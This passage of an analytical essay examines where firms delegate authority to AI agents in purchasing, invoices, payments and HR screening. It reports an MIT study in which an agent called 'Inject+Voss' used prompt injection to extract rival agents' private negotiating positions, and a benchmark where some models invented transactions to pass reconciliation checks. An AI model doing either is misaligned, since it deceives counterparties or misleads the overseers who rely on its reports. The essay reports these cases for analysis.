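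The theory that software takes over routine work first fits this evidence poorly. It implies that invoice processing would come before programming, and it doesn't clearly explain why knowledge management came second in McKinsey's table. Knowledge management mostly involves finding, organising and summarising what an organisation knows. Language models can do much of this with unstructured documents and read-only access, so its high rank is weak evidence of delegated authority.

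Tinkoff and colleagues favour the value explanation, under which organisations scale agents where their industry has most to gain. Retailers and consumer goods companies, for example, use them most often in marketing and sales. But organisations surveyed by McKinsey most often reported cost savings from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, and supply chain and manufacturing are both near the bottom of the table for agents. This does not refute the explanation, because the cost question covered all kinds of AI and organisations answered only for functions where they used it. But it makes it hard to infer a function's value from its rank in the table.

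Finance may also be less legible in practice than it looks. In Forrester's survey, 65% of respondents named fragmented or inconsistent data as an obstacle to wider use of AI, and only 16% said data flowed between their systems well enough that most workflows needed no manual consolidation. Autonomous use was more common in financial services, technology and business services (15% to 19%) than in travel, retail, media and advertising (5% to 9%). Forrester attributes slower progress in travel, media and advertising partly to more fragmented data and less standardised workflows.

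This is the most direct support for the legibility claim in any of the surveys, but it has two weaknesses. Airwallex, the sponsor, sells financial infrastructure, and Forrester recommends relying on providers of such infrastructure, so Airwallex gains if readers blame fragmented data. Technology companies also differ from hotels in many ways besides their records, such as how many engineers they employ. McKinsey's data have a similar problem. The 92 respondents who reported the largest financial benefits from AI were more likely than others to have organised their company's data into a linked structure and over three times as likely to be scaling agents in most functions, but they also spent more on AI.

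Good records probably make it easier to give an agent authority, but they are a poor guide to which department does so first. Coding's lead over finance fits better with differences in how easily people can check the work and in who builds the agents.

### A comparison within accounts payable

Departments differ in their tasks, staff, software and stakes, so a single firm could learn more by comparing cases within accounts payable that use the same agent. The firm would measure the agent's approval limit and the share of cases the agent closes without a person.

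| Cases to compare | Main difference | Result that would support its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices at a subsidiary on the shared ERP system, and at one that keeps orders in emails and spreadsheets | Legibility | Higher limit at the subsidiary on the shared system |
| Deliveries that the warehouse counts, and deliveries that a clerk enters from the driver's note | Ease of checking | Higher limit for counted deliveries |
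| Posting an invoice, and paying the same invoice | Reversibility | The agent posts alone but needs approval to pay |
| A subsidiary with 50,000 invoices a year, and one with 500, on the same system | Value of automation | Higher limit at the larger subsidiary |

Comparing the deliveries is useful because both kinds of purchase can have an order, a delivery receipt and an invoice with matching quantities, but only the warehouse's count provides independent evidence that the goods arrived. If the firm gives the agent the same limit for both, it is relying on the existence of a record, whereas a higher limit for counted goods means it cares whether the record is a real check. A software company could compare two sets of programs, both under version control but only one with thorough tests, to see where it lets agents merge their own changes.

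The subsidiaries are harder to compare, because a firm may connect its largest or best-run subsidiary to the shared system first. Baker and Hubbard handled the same problem with trucks by looking at changes over time. The firm could likewise compare how the agent's limit changes when a subsidiary moves to the shared system with how it changes over the same period at subsidiaries still waiting to move. The result would be more convincing if the order of the moves depended on something unrelated to the invoices, such as when an old software licence expired. If limits rose soon after each move, better records would be the likely cause. If they rose at every subsidiary at once, for instance after the release of a more reliable model, poor records were probably not what had limited delegation.

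## Finance operations and purchasing

Product launches and pilots from 2026 show what an agent is allowed to do at particular steps of a purchase, which surveys of whole departments do not. Together they give an example for most stages of buying the 40 pumps.

| Step | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Draft | AWS Marketplace turns a short description into a list of requirements (November 2026) |
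| Approval | None, though a rule can waive approval for small purchases | AWS Marketplace (November 2026) |
| Negotiation | Act alone within limits | Walmart's automated supplier negotiations (July 2026) |
| Order | Act alone within limits | Selected software on AWS Marketplace (November 2026) |
| Delivery receipt | None | A clerk still counts the pumps |
| Invoice and three-way match | Draft | Microsoft's Payables Agent (May 2026) |
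| Exception | Depends on amount and risk | Lio's purchasing agents, by the vendor's account (October 2026) |
| Month-end close | Draft | Microsoft's Copilot suggests bank reconciliations (2026) |
| Payment | Act after approval | Pilot by BILL, Visa and Billtrust (October 2026) |

Agents can already place some orders on their own, but the orders in the table are for software, which is easier to buy this way than pumps. The agents that handle invoices mostly prepare work for a person.

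### Buying within a budget

Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that companies using AWS Marketplace, the online business software shop run by Amazon's cloud division, can now give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person. In one example, an employee asks an agent to build a website whose login page needs an outside sign-in service. Previously the agent might have had to wait for someone to approve the purchase. With permission to buy, it could start a free trial or pay for a month's use, then test the service in a working prototype.

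Haranas (2026) explains in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* that a developer connects the agent to the Marketplace catalogue and to a payment service that uses x402, a protocol for payments by agents. The charge goes on the company's existing AWS bill and is subject to the budgets and controls its finance team already uses. Only selected products are available, and their sellers must first register with AWS and go through its review. Marketplace also has a checkout assistant that guides a purchase in conversation but asks a person to confirm it. Marketplace therefore offers both the third and fourth degrees of authority.

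This purchase is safer to delegate than buying the pumps for several reasons. Nobody has to count a delivery, because the software arrives online. The charge appears on a bill the company already receives, so a fraudster can't divert the money by sending new bank details in the seller's name. If the agent chooses badly, the company can stop a pay-as-you-go service after a month, whereas it might have to persuade the pump supplier to take back 40 pumps.

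A budget limits only what the company spends, though. A sign-in service that costs €50 a month may hold the login details of every customer. As Shao notes, a company that lets an agent buy a tool may still need its IT staff to check how the vendor handles data. In a June 2026 survey by the review site G2, 39% of business software buyers said IT security reviews caused the most delay after they chose a vendor.

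Agents are starting to do that check as well. Adam Markowitz, chief executive of the compliance company Drata, told Shao that a review can cover 50 to 60 requirements and that an agent can cut weeks of correspondence to minutes. For each requirement, the agent quotes the passage in the vendor's documents that supports its conclusion, which makes its reading easy to verify, but the passage itself may be wrong. An outside auditor's report on the vendor is better evidence than the vendor's own answers to a questionnaire, just as the warehouse's count is better evidence than the supplier's delivery note.

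AWS says buyers report 70% faster discovery and 60% less time spent on procurement, but its own figures cover Marketplace in general rather than purchases by agents. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of Marketplace, argues that speed matters most now and that the buyer is responsible for setting the limits. AWS gains from faster sales, while the customer bears most of the cost of a bad purchase.

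Customers seem to be more cautious. The consulting firm BCG surveyed more than 200 technology executives and buyers for its 2026 study of technology purchasing. The study distinguishes agents that only recommend, agents that do the work but need approval for significant decisions, and agents that decide and act within set boundaries. A clear majority of companies keep a person in control. BCG also found that respondents reported high internal benefits, such as faster processing, more often than better results with suppliers, which are what a negotiating agent is meant to achieve.

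### Negotiating with suppliers

Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale to make binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). This is surprising if records alone determine delegation, since supplier negotiation scored only 4 out of 12 for legibility. The companies could delegate this work partly because it is an unusually tidy kind of negotiation, and partly because nobody was doing it before.

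Walmart's best-known figures on automated negotiation predate current language models. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes a pilot in Canada with software from the start-up Pactum. The software reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and also got longer to pay. After Walmart extended the system to other countries, the software reached agreement with 68% of suppliers.

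Most of the suppliers were small and had previously received standard terms, because negotiating with them would have cost more in buyers' time than it could save. The software offered trades between terms such as price and payment period, within ranges that Walmart had set. These terms are numbers, so a company can write down in advance which combinations it will accept. Other negotiations are hard to delegate because facts are missing, such as a supplier's real alternatives or an old favour, but few of these facts matter much when the stakes are a few days of credit.

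A closing rate is also a weak measure of quality, since an agent can close more deals by giving more away. The 1.5% saving is more informative, but DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, was a Walmart purchasing executive. A stronger test would have randomly assigned similar suppliers to the software, a human buyer or the standard terms, then compared prices and deliveries a year later.

Vladimir Keil, whose company Lio sells purchasing agents, makes the same argument about neglected suppliers. He says large companies used to ignore purchases below $50,000 because they lacked the staff to negotiate them. In his view, even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk there, because it is better than not negotiating. That is true only if the agent can't make things worse. An agent might agree to a longer contract in return for a discount, or press a small supplier so hard that the supplier stops giving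 the company priority when parts are scarce.

Keil also says that saving 1% on purchases is worth as much as 10% more sales. This holds for a company with a profit margin of 5% whose purchases equal half its sales. If the margin were 10%, the same saving would be worth only 5% more sales.

His account of how customers extend authority is more useful. He says no company starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first, Lio's agent proposes a move in each round, and a person reviews it before the agent carries it out, which provides feedback about the customer's preferences. Customers come to trust the agent with negotiations worth $10,000 or $20,000, and some later let it negotiate alone on purchases worth tens or even hundreds of thousands. For long-term contracts worth hundreds of millions, engineers stay involved, and the agent gives them information during the talks.

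In one example of this support, a supplier asks for a 10% price increase because oil prices have risen by 10%, and the system shows that oil-based materials make up only 30% of the part's cost. Keil says the fair increase is about 4%, but simple multiplication gives 3%, and the transcript does not explain the difference. A human negotiator who saw the figure could question it before using it, which an agent negotiating alone might not do.

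Starting small reduces the loss from early mistakes, but a clean record with small purchases is limited evidence about large ones. Suppose an agent completes 100 negotiations without a serious error. By a standard statistical rule, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If a serious error cost the full value of the deal, a 3% error rate would mean an expected loss of $600 on a $20,000 purchase and $15,000 on a $500,000 purchase. The rule also applies only if later negotiations resemble the earlier ones, and larger deals usually have more unusual terms and give suppliers more reason to study the agent's weaknesses.

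Some suppliers will use their own agents. PYMNTS describes research led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro at MIT in which AI agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. One agent that was instructed that only winning mattered often lost deals because its counterparts walked away. The overall winner reasoned carefully before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, which suggests that companies can profitably delegate at least the preparation.

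Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the other side's AI follows them. It got opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions. This is a serious problem for a purchasing department, because its agent needs to know the highest acceptable price to stay below it. A spending limit does not help, because an agent that paid the maximum every time would still be within its authority. One precaution is to keep the maximum in a separate program that only accepts or rejects a proposed price, although a supplier might still estimate the maximum from a series of rejected offers.

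### Diella and public tenders in Albania

Albania has nominally gone further than any of these companies. In September 2025 it appointed Diella, an AI system, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Edi Rama said the appointment would help make public tenders free of corruption, and the government planned to transfer procurement responsibilities to the system gradually.

A presidential decree authorised Rama to oversee the creation and operation of Diella, a virtual AI minister, so he, not the software, is answerable for it. The appointment did not in itself give Diella authority over any tender.

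Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. By mid-2025 it had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, but the portal's existing software produced them. After the appointment, Rama showed parliament a video of Diella giving a speech, and opposition members protested.

Its work in procurement seems to have remained mostly a plan. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a page from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year. She was speaking at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, the UN's project and procurement office, to advise Albania's central purchasing body for six months.

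That body now runs a new system of centralised procurement. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that Rama said at the system's presentation that technology would support every step while decisions would remain human. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes Diella's part in the launch as a video message explaining the reform. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", to join Diella in the system. As of November 2026, Diella still had its title, but by Rama's description it had at most the authority to read and draft.

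The National Agency for Information Society, which developed Diella, is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation does not concern anything Diella did, but it weakens the argument that replacing officials with software would remove corruption. If Diella ever scored bids, discretion would move to its designers, as it did under Robodebt, and they could favour a bidder in every tender at once.

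### Invoices and expenses

Once the pumps and the supplier's bill have arrived, the next step is to process the documents. Microsoft's Payables Agent, part of its Business Central accounting software, became generally available in an update that began reaching customers on 8 May 2026. Braintree's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) explains that the agent can read a mailbox, open an invoice, match it to the firm's data and prepare the transaction. A person has to approve each invoice it prepares, and the agent does not authorise payment, although Microsoft describes this as automating accounts payable from end to end.

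For the pumps, such an agent could prepare an entry for €8,820 and gather the order and delivery receipt. This would save typing and searching, which are a large part of the cost of processing an ordinary invoice, but the clerk would still decide what to do about the €420 difference.

Even an agent that only drafts depends on the firm's list of suppliers. Suppose the pump supplier is listed twice, once with an old bank account. If the agent links the invoice to the wrong entry, the supplier's name, the pumps and the amount on the invoice will still look right to the approver. Braintree therefore recommends removing duplicate suppliers and outdated account codes before switching the agent on. It also recommends testing the control that stops all of the agent's tasks, so that staff have used it before they need it.

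Braintree, a consultancy that sells Microsoft's software and advice on using it, suggests lighter approval for routine, low-value invoices from known suppliers. New suppliers, new types of transaction and large amounts would need a second approval, whatever the agent recommends. A firm might reserve other decisions for people, such as tax treatment, large write-offs and deals with related parties, such as a company owned by a director. These decisions can be as well recorded as any other, but they involve larger possible losses or need more judgement, which supports the view that good records are only one condition for delegation. Because Braintree sells the software, its account is better evidence of what the product does than of how many firms use it safely.

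BILL, which makes bill-payment software for smaller businesses, has added agents with similarly limited roles. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Unveils New Agentic Capabilities for Finance Teams*, reports that they help prevent payment errors, answer questions and organise incoming documents.

Microsoft planned to release an Expense Agent in late 2026 to help employees capture receipts and submit expense reports. Reviewing those reports to protect the employer is a separate task. A reviewing agent can easily compare a €90 dinner with a €60 limit or find the same receipt in two claims, but it can't tell from the receipt whether the other guest was a customer or a friend. Expense claims are still plausible candidates for approval by an agent, because most are small and an employer can usually recover a mistaken payment from a current employee.

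### Reconciliation and the month-end close

At the end of each month, accountants close the books. They record the month's costs, correct errors, and reconcile the accounts, which means checking the firm's records against outside ones such as the bank statement. Then they finalize the balances that start the next month. Braintree notes that before the latest agents, Microsoft's Copilot could suggest a bank reconciliation, but a person opened the record and decided what to do.

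An error here can last much longer than an error in one invoice. Suppose the supplier's invoice had arrived in April instead of on 19 March. The firm received the pumps in March, so at month-end it would record an estimated debt of €8,400, known as an accrual. When the invoice for €8,820 arrived, somebody would have to remove the estimate. If an agent recorded the invoice but left the estimate in place, the books would show a cost of €17,220 for the pumps and a debt of €8,400 that the firm does not owe.

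The April bank reconciliation would not reveal the mistake, because the firm did pay €8,820 and the bank statement shows the same amount. The false debt would carry over into May and every month after it. If the agent handled 100 accruals of €8,400 a month and failed to clear 2% of them, there would be 24 false debts after a year, worth €201,600. That is twelve times the total after the first month, even though the agent's error rate would not have changed.

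The accounting start-up Penrose tested for this kind of error accumulation in AccountingBench, published in July 2025. It had language models close a year of books for a real software business, month by month, and compared the results with an accountant's. The best models stayed close to the accountant's figures in the first months but were off by more than 15% by the end. Some models also used unrelated transactions to make the accounts agree and pass the automatic checks.

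Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the test, so the 15% is a poor guide to what an agent would do now. The design is still the right one for deciding on authority, because a test of single invoices, or even of a single month, can't measure errors that carry over. The reconciliation check also became a target, which matters because an agent can make two totals agree by finding the missing transaction or by inventing one, and the totals will look the same either way.

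A firm can catch many such errors with little effort if it looks for them directly. A list of accruals more than 60 days old would show the false debt for the pumps, and a person who knew the firm had paid the supplier could remove it in a minute. Closing the same month twice, once with the agent and once without, would take more work but could reveal errors that nobody had thought to look for.

General accuracy figures can be misleading here too. Seema Amble of a16z said on the podcast with Keil that at 70 to 80% accuracy, staff may still have to review all of the data because they don't know which entries are wrong. A less accurate agent that reliably flagged its doubtful entries could save more work than a more accurate one that didn't.

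### Paying an approved invoice

A business that approves an invoice in its accounting software may still need an employee to pay it by hand on the supplier's website, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026). Suppliers often take payment through such portals, each with its own login. The buyer's records may be complete, but another company controls the portal and may have added tests to keep software out.

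On 20 October 2026 the card network Visa, BILL and Billtrust, which runs payment portals for suppliers, announced a pilot to automate this step with AI agents. Although the agents don't decide what to pay, Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reports that they can start and complete invoice payments without human authentication.

According to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents*, a person at the buyer first approves the invoice and payment instructions. BILL's agent, which is registered in a Visa directory, then goes to the supplier's portal, where Billtrust confirms its identity instead of requiring the usual login and any CAPTCHA. The agent pays with tokenised credentials, a digital substitute for the buyer's payment details. Suppliers can still apply their own rules for accepting payments,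 and can see the authorisation and the result.

In terms of the five degrees, BILL's agent acts after approval. In the pilot, a person still decides whether to pay, and the agent replaces only an employee's typing. For the pumps, the finance manager would approve €8,820 to the supplier, and the agent would enter that payment in the portal. The pilot therefore differs less from Microsoft's product than the announcements suggest. Both require a person to approve the invoice, but Microsoft's agent does its work before that approval.

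Approval could become less specific over time. Business Standard notes that many business invoices are recurring and predictable. If a manager could approve a year of monthly rent invoices at once, the agent would make the eleven later payments without anyone checking each one. The agent would then be closer to acting alone within limits, even though a person had formally approved every payment.

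The pilot also avoids having an agent work under an employee's login. FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026) reports that tokenised credentials replace shared logins and that the system checks the agent's identity and permissions. The supplier can therefore distinguish the agent from the employee, as attribution requires.

*BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the companies involved call the pilot the first live one of its kind. Real payments are going through, but it is too early to judge the results because the companies have not disclosed how many payments there are or how large they are. They also have not said when the service will be more widely available. Melio's rival agents use suppliers' existing billing systems without asking the suppliers to enrol. Demand may be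 modest at first. In a PYMNTS survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses, 31% wanted their bank or other financial institution to offer AI for tracking bills, but only 21% wanted it for paying them.

### Why authority stops before the money moves

Payments and changes to bank details are among the best-recorded events in a firm. If a lack of records were the main obstacle to delegation, these steps would be among the first that firms delegated to agents.

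Fraud is one reason records are not enough. As in the earlier bank details example, a forged request can leave much the same record as a genuine one. A criminal who has read the supplier's emails can quote the order number and send the request in the week the €8,820 is due. More internal records don't help, so the firm needs to confirm the request through a channel the criminal does not control, such as a phone call to a known number.

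An agent is exposed to the same deception and also to prompt injection. If a message fools one company's agent, the criminal can try it on every other company that uses the same product.

Better outside checks could change this. In October 2026 Visa also announced a service that checks whether a supplier is legitimate and another that confirms the identity of the person using a virtual card, a card number issued for online payments. Both are in pilot use, and FinWave Japan reports that Visa plans to release them generally in 2027. Visa offers controls that restrict payments by amount or region as well. An agent that could check suppliers independently would have some of the assurance that the telephone call provides. But confirming that the pump supplier exists does not necessarily confirm that the new bank account belongs to it.

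The finality of a payment determines how much time the firm has to notice a mistake. A fraudster who receives a bank transfer can move the money on within minutes, so an audit at the end of the month comes too late. A buyer can often dispute a card payment, so agents may get permission to pay by card before they can send transfers, even when the invoice and records are the same. The AWS bill offers similar protection, since the company has time to question a charge before the bill is due.

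The third reason is that a person is held responsible for losses. A finance manager who releases a bad payment risks her job and, in some cases, legal action. If she delegates the release to an agent, she remains responsible but no longer sees each payment. The firm gets the savings from the clerk's hours, so she may gain little from taking that risk. Her incentives are the reverse of those of a worker who delegates too much because her employer bears the losses. Executives of US public companies have further reason for caution because the law requires them to personally certify the company's accounts and controls.

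BCG's survey is consistent with this account. In it, 71% of respondents named trust in autonomous decisions as an organisational barrier to using agents in technology purchasing, and 53% named accountability for the agent's actions. About a third named the cost of preparing data and modernising systems. The respondents buy technology rather than release payments, and the barriers people mention most are not always the ones that determine whether an organisation uses agents. Records may also affect trust, since 48% were concerned about whether anyone could audit the agent's decisions.

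Vendors also expect agents' authority to depend on the amount at stake. Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at the compliance company Vanta, told Shao that agents would make more small, frequent purchases alone, while deals worth seven figures or more would always involve a person. But the amount alone is a poor guide to where a person is needed, because a change to a supplier's bank details may redirect every later payment without moving any money itself. A firm could reasonably let an agent pay €8,820 to an account it has used for years, and still require a telephone call before the agent pays €50 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week.

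## Human resources

Human resources work consists of transactions and judgements about people. Transactions, such as booking leave, changing an address, updating pay or setting up a new employee's accounts, carry out a decision that somebody has already made or that a rule settles. Judgements include screening applicants and appraising, promoting or dismissing staff. McKinsey's 7% for human resources combines the two, which hides a large difference between them. In the deployments that companies describe, agents complete transactions from start to finish, while hiring software mostly scores and ranks applicants for a recruiter. Both kinds of work leave plenty of digital records, so records alone can't explain the difference.

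### From a signed contract to working accounts

Suppose the firm that bought the pumps hires an accounts payable clerk in January to start on 1 February. An HR administrator enters her name, job title, department, manager and start date in the personnel system. Microsoft's *What is HR driven provisioning?* explains that the new record can trigger the system to create a user account in the company's directory, which other programs check when somebody logs in. Microsoft's software can then automatically enable the account, add the clerk to groups such as accounts payable, and email her manager a temporary access pass.

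Fixed rules can do all of this without an AI agent if the record is right. An agent becomes useful when the rules don't cover a case, for example if her job title matches no group or her manager writes that she needs the bank's portal by Wednesday. Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, has launched an agent called Sana for ITSM (IT service management) that starts from the same new-hire record. It arranges accounts and hardware, pauses where the firm's existing rules require approval, and logs its actions alongside those of staff. If a case needs judgement, it collects the background and passes the case to the right team. Workday's announcement describes how the product is meant to work but gives no results.

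An agent that creates accounts also grants access. Suppose the manager asks for the new clerk to have "the same access as Tomas", who used to work in the warehouse and can still record deliveries as well as enter invoices. If the agent copies his permissions, the new clerk can do both, which breaks the segregation of duties. The request belongs to the fifth degree of authority because it changes what somebody else may do, even though it looks like routine onboarding. The firm could let the agent assign only the standard permissions for each job and have it send every other request to a person. Removing a wrong permission takes seconds but doesn't undo anything the clerk has already done with it.

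### What the resolution rates measure

IBM runs a well-documented HR agent, AskHR, for its own staff. IBM's *AskHR* describes how the company merged 25 chatbots into a single assistant and later let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A manager can ask AskHR to transfer an employee or produce an employment verification letter, and it does so directly in the underlying system. IBM has nearly 90,000 employee transfers a year. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* reports about 80 automated tasks, including vacation requests and managers' changes to pay.

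AskHR acts without HR staff in these cases, but the manager still chooses whom to transfer. According to the HR news site UNLEASH (2026), AskHR classifies each request, routes it to an area such as payroll, and then triggers a task or writes a reply. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, launched similar agents for employees in October 2026. *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026) explains that the agent interprets an employee's request and chooses the next step, while a separate program runs workflows that an administrator built.

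In both products, much of the language model's discretion lies in interpreting the request. For example, "I'm leaving on Friday" could mean a day off or a resignation, and if the model chooses the wrong workflow, the software will still run it as designed.

IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* reports that 94% of more than 11.5 million interactions in 2024 stayed within AskHR. The other 6%, about 690,000, went to an HR specialist. IBM calls the 94% "containment", which measures how often no person had to step in, not whether the answers were right. An interaction counts as contained if the employee believes a wrong answer about sick pay, and it might also count if the employee gives up.

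IBM had also closed its global HR email address and telephone number, so its 21,000 first-line managers could get support only through AskHR. Satisfaction, on a scale from −100 to +100, fell to −35 over the following year. It has since risen to +74, which is better evidence that the service works than the 94% figure is. The consultancy HFS Research attributes the 94% more to IBM's standardised workflows and single entry point than to the technology. If that is right, IBM's experience supports the legibility claim for transactions, because the company made the work uniform before delegating it.

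Other published figures have similar gaps. ServiceNow, another vendor, cites a 98% "deflection rate" for the City of Raleigh's internal assistant, but much of that work seems to be IT support. Zendesk's 300 early customers ran 6 million workflows in five weeks, an average of 20,000 each, but that figure doesn't show how many problems were solved. Microsoft comes closer to measuring accuracy. Employees who used its internal agent were 25% more likely to get a correct answer than with the previous HR tool, and 31% less likely to open a support ticket. But a 25% improvement could mean going from 40% correct to 50%, or from 76% to 95%, and a firm would want to know which before letting the agent change employees' pay.

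### The applicants nobody hired

Someone can usually check whether an HR transaction produced the right result, for example by seeing whether a clerk can log in on 1 February. A hiring decision may leave a fuller record, with the application, every score, the interviewers' notes and the time of each step, and still be impossible to check, because the firm sees how the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed.

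Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 similar jobs and an agent chooses whom to hire. After a year, 40 of the 50 are doing well. An 80% success rate sounds good, but its meaning depends on the 950 people whose outcomes are unknown:

| Rejected applicants who would have done well | Suitable people among all 1,000 | Good hires expected from a lottery | Good hires by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (10%) | 135 | about 7 | 40 |
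| 380 (40%) | 420 | 21 | 40 |
| 760 (80%) | 800 | 40 | 40 |

The firm's log would be the same in every row, even though the agent is excellent in the top row and no better than random selection in the bottom row.

Freddie Mac's test of mortgage underwriting avoided this problem because it included loans that the underwriters had doubted. An employer could do something similar by hiring a few rejected applicants at random, though few managers would agree to it. Interviewing a random sample of them is cheaper. If interviewers would have shortlisted 10 out of 50 rejected applicants, the agent had probably overlooked between 85 and 300 such people. But an interview is another judgement, so it can't show who would have done the job well.

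Training or testing the agent on past hiring doesn't solve the problem either. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that earlier studies compared models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, which may themselves have been wrong or biased. An agent that agrees with recruiters 95% of the time has learned their preferences, which may include those errors and biases.

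Promotion and dismissal have the same gap in evidence, since nobody sees how the person passed over would have done the job or how the dismissed employee would have performed the following year. Appraisal is slightly different because the employee stays, but the main record of her performance may be her manager's rating, which is the judgment being evaluated.

In the net-gain formula, the chance of catching an error in time is therefore close to zero for a wrong rejection. Most of the loss also falls on the applicant, who rarely learns of the error.

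### How language models screen résumés

Because data on real outcomes are missing, researchers write résumés whose correct ranking they already know. Castleman and colleagues took 186 real job descriptions and generated a résumé for each that met all of the requirements. They then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications, and asked nine language models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose. When three qualifications differed, Claude Sonnet 4 picked correctly 99% of the time. When only one differed, it was correct 87% to 93% of the time, and nearly all of its errors were refusals to choose. On anonymised real résumés, the models' accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on average.

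Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The harder limitation is that the test covers only pairs in which one candidate has every qualification the other has and more. Recruiters more often have to decide whether, say, five years' experience outweighs a degree, and the test would have no correct answer to score those decisions against.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) applied a similar method to four more recent models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and repeating each evaluation 20 times. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second in a pair. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. A firm that knows about this problem can reduce it cheaply by showing the model each pair in both orders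 and giving a person the cases where the answers disagree.

The form of the question also affected the results. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. But when the question was whether to shortlist the candidate, the model's answer was yes every time for both versions. A log of those yes-or-no answers would look consistent but would not show that the model had failed to apply the requirements.

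The choice of model also affects who is rejected. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) proposes a screening system and reports that the three OpenAI models it used as judges reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés. Two of the models were successive versions, and the older one, GPT-5.1, gave higher scores on average than GPT-5.2. A routine software update could therefore change who gets an interview even if the employer's requirements stay the same.

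Evidence on bias is mixed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked whether to call each applicant for a telephone screening. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, or about 21 extra calls per thousand applicants. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models tested for gender favoured women, though GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender.

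Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction in salary estimates. They gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in several male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. However, the men's versions also used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's "empathetic". When they used the same wording for both on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

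An employer that tested its agent for bias in shortlisting would therefore know little about bias in its salary offers. Large differences in individual cases may also average out to zero. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one version of a résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some favour the disadvantaged group, so the difference could be random variation. Even so, random variation of that size could put an applicant below the cut-off.

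Applicants use language models too, which can introduce a bias that human screeners did not have. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had generated to equivalent ones written by people. An applicant could gain an advantage by guessing which model the employer uses and writing a résumé with it.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies AI for employment decisions, including hiring and performance evaluation, as "high-risk". The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October. The EU postponed them from August 2026, the date given in The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026), partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended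 to December 2027*, notes that the duties, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, remain unchanged. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person.

In the leading US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

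Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's response of 10 November, which asked the judge to break up the collective and refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday says these class actions could include millions of applicants. It describes itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions", since each customer switches on and configures the features. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

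Part of the dispute is about records. To belong to the collective, applicants must show that Workday's software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Detailed logs don't much help a rejected applicant if only the vendor or employer can see them.

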